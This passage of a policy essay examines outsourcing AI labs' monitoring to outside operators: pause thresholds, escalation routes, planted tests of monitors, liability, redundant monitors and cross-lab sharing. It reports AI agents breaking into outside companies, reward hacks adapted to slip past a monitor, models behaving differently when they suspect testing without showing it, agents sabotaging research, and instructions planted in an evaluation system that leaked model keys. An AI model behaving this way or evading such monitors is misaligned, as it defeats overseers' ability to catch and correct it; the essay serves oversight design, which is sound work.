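For the payments to work, someone would have to decide which stops were wrongful, and that can be hard. If an operator stops an agent that seems to be preparing an attack, the lab can argue that the attack would never have happened. Sometimes the agent's written reasoning would settle the dispute. In other cases a neutral reviewer would have to judge, and an operator that expected to lose these disputes would hesitate to act.

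Choosing a smaller step also reduces the conflict. Suppose one customer might use a model to do $100,000 of harm. Suspending the account for a day would cost $5,000 if the customer were innocent, so it is worth doing if the chance of misuse is above about 5%. Pausing the model for everyone, at a cost of $10 million, would make sense only if the operator were about 99% sure. An operator allowed to suspend accounts would rarely need to pause the model to stop one misuser, but it might need to if a fault in the model could affect every customer at once.

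Time limits work in a similar way. Suppose the $10 million is the cost of a week's pause and the cost is proportional to time, so a four-hour pause costs about $240,000. If four hours are enough to find out whether the alert is real, and the pause holds off the harm in the meantime, the threshold falls to about 0.2% for someone who bears every cost and 2.3% for the lab. They would still disagree about alerts between those figures, but that range is much narrower than 9% to 50%. A lab could therefore let an operator pause a model for four hours at little risk to itself, as long as the contract limited how often the operator could do it.

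A pause isn't necessary if the harm builds slowly. If the $100 million of harm would accumulate evenly over 100 hours, waiting an hour on an alert with a 30% chance of being real would cost $300,000 on average, far less than the $7 million expected cost of stopping at once. The operator should use that hour to ask the lab what the agent is doing. But if all the harm would happen in the first minute, the operator has no time to ask, and somebody must have decided beforehand what the system should do.

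This favours letting an operator take limited steps from a written list, each with a time limit. Automatic steps would run inside the lab's serving system, and the lab would test new rules before they applied to everyone. The operator could recommend larger or longer steps, and the lab would have to respond. When monitoring the lab's internal use, the operator should start with a shorter list, because it would often mistake staff tests for misbehaviour. It could hold a command for a few minutes while it asked the engineer about it, but it should rarely halt a research project by itself.

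### If the lab says no

If an operator recommends a stop and the lab refuses, the operator needs someone else to turn to. Refusals matter most when the operator's estimate lies between the public's threshold and the lab's, from 9% to 50% in the example. In that range, the lab may be acting sensibly in its own interest, so asking the same managers again is unlikely to change their answer.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, set out an escalation route for embedded assessors in September 2026. It has three stages:

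1. Assessors report to a named senior employee who is responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This person must review the findings and oversee the lab's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic.
3. If that fails too, particularly serious concerns go to a government body, in a report with few redactions.

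They recommend that labs adopt the first two stages now and add the government stage as embedded assessment matures, because labs may be less willing to let assessors in voluntarily if the assessors can report them to the government. They also want each lab to publish which recommendations it will adopt and why it declined the others. This amounts to a duty to answer, but on a timetable suited to quarterly reports, whereas an operator with an urgent alert would need an answer within hours.

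The route could also be slow at the second stage. A board committee that meets every few weeks can't decide whether an agent should keep running tonight, so at least one member with authority to act would have to be on call. Charnock and colleagues also don't specify what makes a concern serious enough to escalate. An operator's contract could set a probability and an amount of harm above which any refusal automatically goes to the committee. An operator's estimates for rare events are hard to check, but even a rough rule would prevent a manager from quietly withholding a refusal from the committee.

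An operator would have an advantage over a visiting assessor in using this route, because if the lab had not fixed a problem, the operator would see the same behaviour in the next day's logs. An assessor might not find out until the next visit.

Labs have sometimes acted quickly without any formal process for responding to outside monitors. METR's public report on its spring pilot at Anthropic describes no such process, but when METR found a bug that left some agents' calls to other agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The fix was presumably cheap and in Anthropic's own interest, so we can't infer much from it about how a lab would respond to a recommendation to stop a profitable model.

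OpenAI's pilots have a more definite procedure. Under Transluce's agreement, disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve them, Transluce can also raise its concerns with the committee directly. This right is valuable because managers can't stop a complaint from reaching the people who oversee them.

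But these procedures exist to settle disputes about the terms of an assessment, and they give the assessor no power over a running model. In all the arrangements described so far, the lab's managers or its board make the final decision on whether a model keeps running.

A private operator is probably the wrong body to take that final decision away from a lab. It can't easily judge how much a long shutdown would harm the lab's customers, and it has its own reasons to stop a model too soon or too late. A public agency of the kind Amodei has called for, with legal power to block or withdraw a model, could weigh the harm to everyone and answer for its decision in court. It would be too slow to stop an agent that is about to publish a file, but it could decide whether a model that an operator had paused for four hours should stay off for a month. Until a law creates such an agency, an operator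 that the lab and its board have both overruled can only resign, say in public whatever its contract permits, or rely on whistleblower protection laws.

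## How the monitor could be held to account

The seventh premise is that other people can find and correct an operator's failures. Finding them is the hard part, because a bad operator's misses leave no such record as the warnings that stay on file when a lab ignores a good operator.

### What a quiet year means

When a monitor reports no incidents, there may have been none, or it may have missed them. Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into three outside companies, even though the models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another. It found the break-ins only when an announcement by OpenAI prompted it to reread its records. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that if the labs had kept such incidents to themselves, no independent institution would have discovered them.

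A year in which a monitor catches nothing can be evidence that the monitor is poor. Suppose a lab has one serious incident a year on average, and an observer thinks it equally likely that the monitor catches 90% of incidents or only 10%. The better monitor would catch nothing in about 41% of years, and the worse one in about 90%. After a year with no catches, the observer should put the chance that the monitor is the worse one at 69%. If the lab's models never cause incidents, a year with no catches is no evidence about the monitor, and the observer usually can't tell whether the models cause incidents.

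### Planted tests

Testers can stage incidents to see whether the monitor catches them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners are checking, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside those of real patients.

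Suppose an operator catches all 60 tests planted in a year. If it really missed 5% of such incidents, it would catch each one with probability 0.95 and all 60 with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. That is unlikely enough for the tester to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 5%. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 tests, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%. (A good approximation, if the operator misses none, is to divide three by the number of tests.) Even a few misses raise the limit a lot:

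| Tests planted | Tests missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

These limits apply only to incidents like the planted ones. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic tested a monitor for reward hacking, in which a model in training scores well without doing the task properly. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of the hacks Anthropic already knew about. When Anthropic adapted the hacks to the monitor, about 40% of them fell below its severity threshold. Anthropic considers the adapted tests unrealistically hostile, and perhaps they are, but the same monitor could look good or mediocre depending on who chose the tests.

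The tests also have to cover everything the models do. An operator that receives logs from 60% of a lab's activity could catch every test planted in those logs and still miss 40% of all incidents. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want testers to plant flaws across all agent activity and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. A single test planted in OpenAI's ExploitGym run in July would probably have raised no alert, and someone would then have had to investigate why the monitoring failed.

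Planted tests can reveal whether an operator is careful much faster than real incidents can. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, a careful operator that catches 90% of tests would pass about 99% of the time, while a careless one that catches 50% would pass about 2% of the time. Tests also allow much smaller penalties than the $250 million needed when relying on real incidents alone. With 80 tests a year, the careless operator would miss 32 more than the careful one, so a charge of $312,500 per miss would cancel the $10 million it saved by being careless.

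Testing the operator works only if it can't recognise the tests, because a careless operator could otherwise make an effort only when tested. Pistillo and colleagues note that people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well the monitor performs. In August, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce found that frontier models changed their behaviour slightly depending on whom they believed they were talking to, and that the newer ones no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. An AI screen might likewise take more care when it suspects a test, without leaving any sign of it.

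Testing too often can also cause problems. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts a week from the company's internal monitoring, or 2,600 a year. If 300 planted tests a year reached them, more than a tenth of their cases would be fake, and they would soon learn to expect tests. The results would also go out of date with each new model. A lab that released one every two months and wanted the 1% limit for each would need 1,800 tests a year, which could take up more than two-thirds of those reviews. That many tests would add little to the work of an operator whose analysts read 1,080 alerts a day.

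### Who should plant them

The operator can't plant the tests, since it would be marking its own work. The lab knows best where its agents could do damage, but it has an interest in the result. It could plant easy tests to look safe, or impossible ones to get rid of a troublesome operator.

An outside assessor that neither the lab nor the operator can dismiss would be a better choice to run the tests. It could design them with one or two of the lab's staff, who would insert them and tell nobody. Those staff would need to stay on hand, because an operator with the power to pause a model would act on a test as though it were real. They should reveal the test after the operator decides what to do but before a pause takes effect. Automatic blocks leave no time for this, so tests of them should use accounts and agents that do no real work.

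### What labs publish about their own tests

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines what labs say about how they test their monitoring of agents used internally. "Offline" means the monitor reviews actions after the agent has taken them. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about this kind of monitoring, and neither has published enough for outsiders to judge how well the whole process works.

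Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many reach one. The difference could be large. In the example of a hundred million daily sessions, the first screen flagged 90 of the 100 harmful ones, but analysts escalated only 69 to 73. A lab that published only the first figure would look considerably safer than it was. OpenAI's main published evidence is still the comparison of alerts with employees' reports, which can't measure how much both missed.

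Less is known about the human reviewers than about any other part of the monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of these reviewers at any lab. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic also sometimes updates its filters without measuring whether the new versions discard more real cases. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo, which sells a monitor and has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, so they have a commercial reason to want more testing, but the labs' own statements support their finding.

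GovAI recommends that labs publish four figures: the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of staged attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It adds that the second and third figures mean little unless the staged attacks resemble real ones.

A contract could require an outside operator to publish all of this from its first day, but a lab could already publish the same information about its own monitor without handing over the monitoring. The lack of these figures is therefore a reason to test monitors, whoever runs them. It is also an obstacle to handover, because without the figures nobody could tell whether a new operator was doing better or worse than the lab had.

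### Fast replies and long lists

Planted tests take work, so a contract would probably also set targets for measures that the operator's software records automatically, such as response times and numbers of alerts. An operator can meet these targets without catching any more problems.

One incident at OpenAI shows the problem with judging an operator by its speed. Pistillo and colleagues recount that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't stop for another two and a half hours. If a contract measured the time until somebody opened the alert, the operator would score well, at 18 minutes. It could improve its score by opening every alert immediately without reading it, or by closing difficult cases as harmless.

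Pistillo and colleagues prefer to add up the delays from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to the review, and from the review to the fix. This total is harder to manipulate, but the operator doesn't control all of it, because only the lab can retrain a model. The contract would have to hold the operator responsible for delays up to its recommendation and the lab responsible for delays afterwards.

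Paying the operator by the number of alerts it raises is worse, because it could inflate the count by lowering its threshold or reporting each step of one incident separately. If it were paid more for raising fewer alerts, it could earn the most by switching the monitor off.

A target works better with a second measure that gets worse when the operator cheats on the first. If the contract rewards speed, a second team can reread a random sample of closed alerts, much as engineers repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. If it rewards short lists, the tester can track the miss rate on planted tests. Neither measure would show how the operator copes in a crisis. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 alerts from one incident would take nearly two years to clear, though staff would presumably work faster in a crisis. A tester could check how much faster by planting many tests in a single day.

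### Licences, duties and certificates

Governments already regulate firms that monitor other organisations' computer systems. Since April 2022, Singapore has required firms that sell this monitoring to hold a licence, and selling it without one is a crime. The people in charge must be "fit and proper", and the firm must keep records of its work. A licence is useful mainly because the government can take it away. But the conditions concern people's honesty more than how many attacks they catch, so an honest firm that misses many attacks could still get a licence.

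The EU's NIS2 directive treats medium-sized and large managed security providers as part of a critical sector. They must manage the risks to their own systems, give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would put similar duties on managed service providers. These rules would be valuable for an AI monitor that held millions of private conversations. But they mostly cover intrusions and failures at the provider itself, so a provider that failed to notice an attack on a client wouldn't obviously break them.

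Certification could come closer to measuring the quality of monitoring. An amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act, in force since February 2025, allows European certification schemes for managed security services. These schemes can set standards for staff competence, but certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. A scheme for operators that monitor AI models could set a maximum miss rate on planted tests and require operators to renew their certificates with each major model.

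It isn't clear how far any of these laws would apply to an operator that monitors AI models. One that watched for agents breaking into computer systems might well count as a security provider, but one that looked for customers asking about pathogens probably wouldn't, even if the same analysts did both jobs.

A weak certificate could also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a lab whose model had injured someone could point to its operator's certificate as proof it had taken care.

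### Suing the provider

A client can sue a provider it thinks was careless. In 2015 the American casino company Affinity Gaming sued Trustwave, a security firm it had hired to investigate a theft of customers' card details. Affinity alleged that Trustwave had declared the breach contained while the attackers still had access, and that this came to light only after Affinity hired another firm, Mandiant.

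The cleaning products company Clorox sued the outsourcing company Cognizant for about $380 million in July 2025. Clorox alleged that in August 2023, workers at the help desk Cognizant ran for it gave employees' passwords to a caller without checking who was calling. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

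Neither case seems to have produced a verdict on whether the provider was careless, so they are poor evidence of what a court would award, but they do suggest how a claim against an AI operator might go. Affinity needed a second firm to discover that the first had failed, and a lab with a single outside monitor might never make that discovery. Cognizant argued that the job was somebody else's, and an AI operator could argue the same unless its contract listed exactly which models and which kinds of harm it covered. Clorox filed its suit nearly two years after the attack, and a frontier lab would have replaced the model several times by then.

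Lawsuits also do little for people outside the contract. If an operator had missed the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to persuade a court that the operator owed it a duty of care. After the Target breach, two banks sued Trustwave, alleging that it had monitored Target's network. Trustwave denied this, and the banks soon withdrew. The lab could sue under its contract, but a lab content with careless monitoring would have no reason to.

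### The rules for outsiders at AI labs

AEF-1 is the closest thing to a professional standard for organisations that examine AI models. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, issued it in December 2025. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum, and describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. It covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, and openness about methods. SecureBio, a member, applies it by saying publicly when its access was insufficient, refusing funding that depends on its results, and not letting labs redact findings because they are unfavourable.

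Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large loopholes. Its employment question covers only jobs that evaluators hold with the lab or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. One person on METR's recent assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about competing interests over the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, although nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

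METR itself disclosed the job talks, and AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers them. But a general duty works best in a small organisation whose members all take it seriously. An operator with hundreds of analysts would need the specific questions that journals ask about conflicts.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that labs should not own or govern the organisations they embed. Those organisations should also have no other significant commercial business with the labs and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A firm with a $30 million monitoring contract could not then evaluate the same lab, which seems right. The ban on payment that depends on findings would also rule out a bonus for each incident found. It should still allow financial penalties when the operator misses a planted test, because the tester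 knows the right answer before the operator looks.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what those words should mean. The requirement doesn't cover an operator's work, because evaluating a model is a different job from monitoring it every day.

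Illinois has gone further than any other American state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 315, signed in July 2026, applies its audit rule to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

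This law would apply to an outside operator only through the lab. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, so if a lab stated in its framework that an outside firm monitored its agents, the auditor could check whether the firm did. The lab would pay any fines. These are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small compared with the cost of careful monitoring. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so victims can't sue under it.

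Hiring an operator could even delay incident reports under the Illinois system. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one has happened. If the operator learned those facts first and spent three days deciding whether to tell the lab, the lab might be able to say that its own 72 hours had just begun. A contract could prevent this by requiring the operator to pass on such facts within a few hours.

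None of these AI rules directly governs a firm that runs a lab's monitoring, so the firm's duties would come almost entirely from its contract with the lab.

### Who checks the checker?

If an assessor tests the operator, somebody has to check that the assessor is honest, and somebody else has to check the checker. This old objection applies to every kind of inspection, but it has extra force in AI because the same small circle might supply the people at every level. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds recurring names on the boards of the AI Evaluator Forum's members and describes most of them as part of a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

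Two experts in Krywko's article make the problem look even harder. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the plan to seat auditors among a lab's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". If each new level of checking needed that much expertise and carried the same risk of capture, there would be too few suitable people for more than one or two levels.

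But checking a monitor takes much less work than running one. In the worked example, the operator has to judge a hundred million sessions a day without knowing the answers. The tester writes perhaps 300 tests a year and knows the answers because it wrote them. Whoever checks the tester can begin by comparing the list of tests with the results, which a careful clerk could do. Judging whether the tests were realistic takes an expert, but only for a few weeks a year.

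The tester could cheat by leaving out tests that the operator had failed. To prevent this, the tester could file each test with a public agency before planting it. The tester could also cheat by warning the operator in advance, which is harder to detect. To check for this, the agency could hire two testers and keep each from knowing about the other's work. If the operator caught 60 out of 60 tests from one tester and 45 out of 60 from the other, the difference would be too large to plausibly be luck. Either one set was much easier or someone had warned the operator.

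Extra checkers help only if they fail for different reasons. If three checkers each miss a certain fault 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they share a donor, an AI model or an idea of what misbehaviour looks like, the figure could be close to 20%. A fourth checker with the same ties would add almost nothing, but an accountant who knew little about AI might notice that the operator had billed for analysts it never employed.

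Somebody must still appoint and pay the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could also commission planted tests and keep the lists. It might be slow or too friendly with the labs, but if it were public, legislators could question its managers, courts could review its decisions and journalists could request its records, none of which is usually possible with a private contract. The chain of oversight would then end with the public, as it does for banks and airlines.

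Victims outside this chain also provide a check, because they can report an attack whatever the operator says, as Hugging Face did. When an agent sabotages research inside a lab, no one outside is likely to notice, so planted tests matter most for internal use.

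## Adding a second monitor, and sharing one between labs

The eighth premise is that replacing the lab's monitor is better than adding a second one. Suppose the lab's monitor and an outside operator's monitor would each miss 20% of incidents. If the operator's monitor replaces the lab's, 20% of incidents still go unnoticed. If both run, an incident goes unnoticed only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are unrelated.

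In practice the misses will be related, because some incidents are hard for anyone to spot. The usual measure is the correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two monitors always miss the same incidents. When each monitor misses a share *m* of incidents, ρ is the chance that both miss one, minus *m*², all divided by *m*(1 − *m*). Rearranging this gives:

chance that both miss = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

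With *m* at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

| Correlation | Incidents that both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A second monitor helps even if it is worse than the first. Suppose the operator misses 40% of incidents because it doesn't know the lab well. Replacing the lab's monitor would double the misses, from 20% to 40%. Adding the operator's monitor would reduce them to about 18%, if the correlation between the two monitors' misses is 0.5. If the operator instead missed only 5%, the two together would miss at most 5%. Replacing the lab's monitor therefore can't catch more incidents than adding a second one, as long as both monitors work as well together as they would alone.

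The calculation also assumes that somebody acts when either monitor raises an alert. If the lab acts only when both raise one, two monitors that each miss 20% together miss 28% at a correlation of 0.5, which is worse than having one monitor. A lab that dismissed the operator's alerts whenever its own monitor raised none would in effect follow this rule.

### Why two monitors miss the same incidents

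**Shared logs** are probably the most important reason. Suppose 10 of every 100 incidents never reach the logs, and each monitor misses 10 of the other 90, for a total of 20, as before. Even if their other misses are unrelated, both monitors will miss the 10 unlogged incidents and about one more. The combined miss rate is 11%, nearly as high as with a correlation of 0.5. An operator with its own source of data, such as network records, would add more than one that relies on the same logs.

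Two monitors built on the same underlying model can have the same blind spots, even if different companies run them. Giving them different instructions would help a little, and using different models would probably help more.

Shared training data limits how different two models can be. Models from rival companies learn from much of the same public text, and people who build monitors study the same few famous incidents. Two monitors built after July 2026 might both be excellent at spotting agents that use a software repository as a message board but poor at spotting new kinds of misbehavior.

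Planted tests could measure the correlation between the two monitors' misses. If each monitor misses 12 of 60 tests, they should have two or three misses in common if their misses are unrelated, and about seven if the correlation is 0.5. The lab could then judge whether the second monitor is worth its fee, or whether to ask the operator to use another model or other data.

### What a second monitor costs

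Suppose a lab has one serious incident a year on average, and a second monitor costs $30 million a year. If the second monitor reduces the miss rate from 20% to 12%, it catches 0.08 more incidents a year, so it is worth its cost if catching an incident prevents at least $375 million of harm. If the two monitors' misses were unrelated, about $190 million would be enough. A lab could reduce the cost by having the operator monitor only its internal agents, which produce far fewer sessions than the public does.

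A second monitor also gives the lab's staff more alerts to handle. In the example of a hundred million daily sessions, one monitor's analysts escalated 200 to 300 false alerts a day, and a second could nearly double that.

Delay matters only if the second monitor checks actions before the agent takes them. If it delays every tool call by half a second, an agent that makes 1,000 calls will take about eight minutes longer. This is a reason to use the second monitor mainly to review actions afterwards.

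Blurred responsibility could do more harm than any of these. If each team relaxes because it expects the other to catch what it misses, and both miss rates rise to 30%, the two monitors will together miss 19.5% at a correlation of 0.5. The lab would then pay for two monitors and catch almost exactly what it used to catch with one. To prevent this, testers could score each monitor separately, and the contract could name the team that must close each alert. Replacement avoids the problem because only one team is responsible, but it gives up a lot just to make responsibility clear.

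### Users who move between models

An operator that served several labs could detect suspicious behavior spread across them, which no lab can see alone. In the earlier example, ten suspicious questions from one account raised the chance that its owner was planning an attack from one in a million to about one in a thousand. If the same person asks five of the questions at one lab and five at another, each lab puts the chance at only 32 in a million. An operator that could connect the two accounts would again put it at about one in a thousand.

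Some people who misuse AI spread their work across several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly banning people who appeared to do this. A covert influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords, and researched how to automate the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group went on to automate it.

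The clearest case for a shared operator involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called "A2Z". In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation on its own service, and OpenAI linked it to A2Z only because Anthropic had published a detailed report. An operator serving both labs might have recognised the group while it was still using Claude.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who used AI agents to attack European political parties and news media. Some of the agents checked findings from different AI models. The hacker used stolen keys to access the models under the names of legitimate customers, and switched between keys so that the activity blended in with the customers' own. Connecting accounts is much harder when the account details belong to someone else.

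But a shared operator can't see what a user does on a model that nobody monitors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's wider operations ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a system that tracked about 25 million SIM cards and ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

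These reports show that misusers combine models, but not how often, because labs publish only cases that they caught and thought notable. In several cases the other model was Chinese or ran locally, so an operator hired by American labs would not have seen what it was used for. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. A shared operator would therefore help most against people who stay with the big commercial services, perhaps because they need the most capable models.

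A monitor shared between labs would also create a new privacy problem, because it could link the questions someone asks one company's chatbot about work to those the same person asks another's about an illness.

### What labs already share

Labs can share some of what they learn without sharing an operator. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats; and capabilities that could cause great harm.

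The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* defines "threats" narrowly, as attempts to manipulate frontier models or get into them without permission, though members may also share information about who is responsible. The definition probably covers a gang that tricks a model into writing malware, but it might not cover someone who asks two labs' models ordinary-looking questions as part of a plot.

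The exchange is also voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that members' lawyers helped define what it covers. The Forum says members have shared safety methods and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). OpenAI separately reports giving industry partners technical details about several hacking groups.

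This kind of sharing works once a lab suspects somebody. It does little to catch a person who looks innocent at every lab, because no lab has anything to report. To find that person, someone has to look at several labs' records together, as American regulators do with trading records to watch the stock market.

### How the New York Stock Exchange handed over its surveillance

American stock exchanges have a legal duty to police trading on their own markets. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) hired FINRA, a private non-profit regulator of stockbrokers, to do its market surveillance and enforcement. Trading had spread across many exchanges, and NYSE's chief operating officer said that no single regulator was responsible for tracking it across all of them. FINRA already did similar work for NYSE's competitors. Most of the roughly 225 staff involved were to move to FINRA.

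Cook (2017), then FINRA's chief executive, reports in *Equity Market Surveillance Today and the Path Ahead* that agreements with 19 exchanges let FINRA monitor 99.5% of US stock trading by volume. In one quarter of 2017, 74% of its cross-market stock alerts pointed to possible manipulation by one participant across several markets, and 54% to possible manipulation by two or more participants acting together.

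These percentages come only from the surveillance designed to look across markets, so high figures are not surprising. They also count alerts, not proven offences. Better evidence comes from FINRA's work on layering, in which a trader places orders without meaning to complete them, to make demand look high. In April 2016 FINRA began sending brokers reports on suspected layering in the orders they handled. A year later its layering alerts had fallen by 82%. Cook points out that some brokers may not have known about the problem, because only part of a trader's scheme went through them. Some traders may have changed tactics, but the fall is large enough to suggest that the wider view was useful.

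NYSE nevertheless took much of the work back when the contract expired at the end of 2015. In a memo to members, NYSE Regulation (2015), the exchange's regulatory arm, said it wanted direct responsibility for monitoring its own markets and wanted to detect and deal with possible violations early. Its chief executive added that its staff's expertise and closeness to the markets would make surveillance more effective, according to the National Law Review. The memo included no example of anything FINRA had missed or handled slowly, so it is weak evidence that outsourcing had failed. NYSE may also have had a legal motive, since exchanges have some protection from lawsuits when they act as regulators.

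FINRA kept the job of investigating misconduct that crossed several markets, because it had most exchanges' data and NYSE did not. NYSE watched its own market, which it knew best, while FINRA looked for misconduct that no exchange could see alone. The exchanges' own monitoring also helped FINRA, which received more than 1,100 referrals from them between 2015 and September 2017.

NYSE had to create an entirely new enforcement department to take the work back. An AI lab that dissolved its monitoring team would likewise have to rebuild it, and until then would have few people able to judge how well the operator was doing. Adding an operator while keeping the lab's own team avoids this problem.

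### Who stayed responsible

NYSE kept its legal duties after hiring FINRA. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2015), published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), records that the exchange kept control over the functions FINRA performed and "ultimate legal responsibility" for them. The SEC's *Staff Paper on Cross-Market Regulatory Coordination* (2020) explains that the same is true of any such service contract, and that the exchange must oversee the organisation it hires. An exchange can give up specified duties only through a formal plan, which the SEC can put into effect after inviting public comment.

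A similar rule for AI would stop a lab from blaming its operator for a missed incident. It would also give the lab a reason to keep enough staff to supervise the operator.

The same SEC paper says that having several bodies review the same trading brings in more expertise but duplicates work and burdens the firms under review. It considers giving all cross-market work to one body and raises the questions of how to choose that body, whether the appointment should be temporary, how to control conflicts of interest, and how to maintain quality. Labs would have to answer the same questions about a shared operator.

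By then the exchanges had another option, a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It gives every exchange access to records from the whole market, so several monitors can each watch all of it. FINRA (2026) still calls such a database essential. An AI version that pooled full conversations would severely harm users' privacy. But labs could pool much less, such as scrambled payment and login details for accounts they had already found mildly suspicious, and let a shared operator look for matches. This would still miss people who raised no suspicion at any lab.

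The comparison with FINRA supports sharing a monitor for misuse by users much more than for misbehaviour by the models themselves. FINRA looks for traders who break the rules, whom an exchange usually wants to catch, and was not mainly looking for faults in NYSE itself. When a lab's own agent sabotages an experiment, records from another lab are unlikely to help, although an operator that had seen a similar fault elsewhere might recognise it sooner.

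### One break-in, several labs

A shared operator would also be a shared point of failure. Kaseya sold software that IT service providers used to manage their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, attackers used flaws in it to take over some providers' systems and send their clients ransomware disguised as routine maintenance. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached about 60 of its direct customers and, through them, up to 1,500 businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which bought nothing from Kaseya, closed hundreds of shops because a company that looked after its cash registers used the software.

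Criminals attack suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers. Anthropic reports that one group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its clients. In another case, an attacker used Claude to help steal data from thousands of organisations through a single supplier.

AI evaluation systems have become targets as well. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system, which then handed over keys to several AI companies' models. The same criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says these attempts failed. A shared operator would hold similar keys, and probably the logs too.

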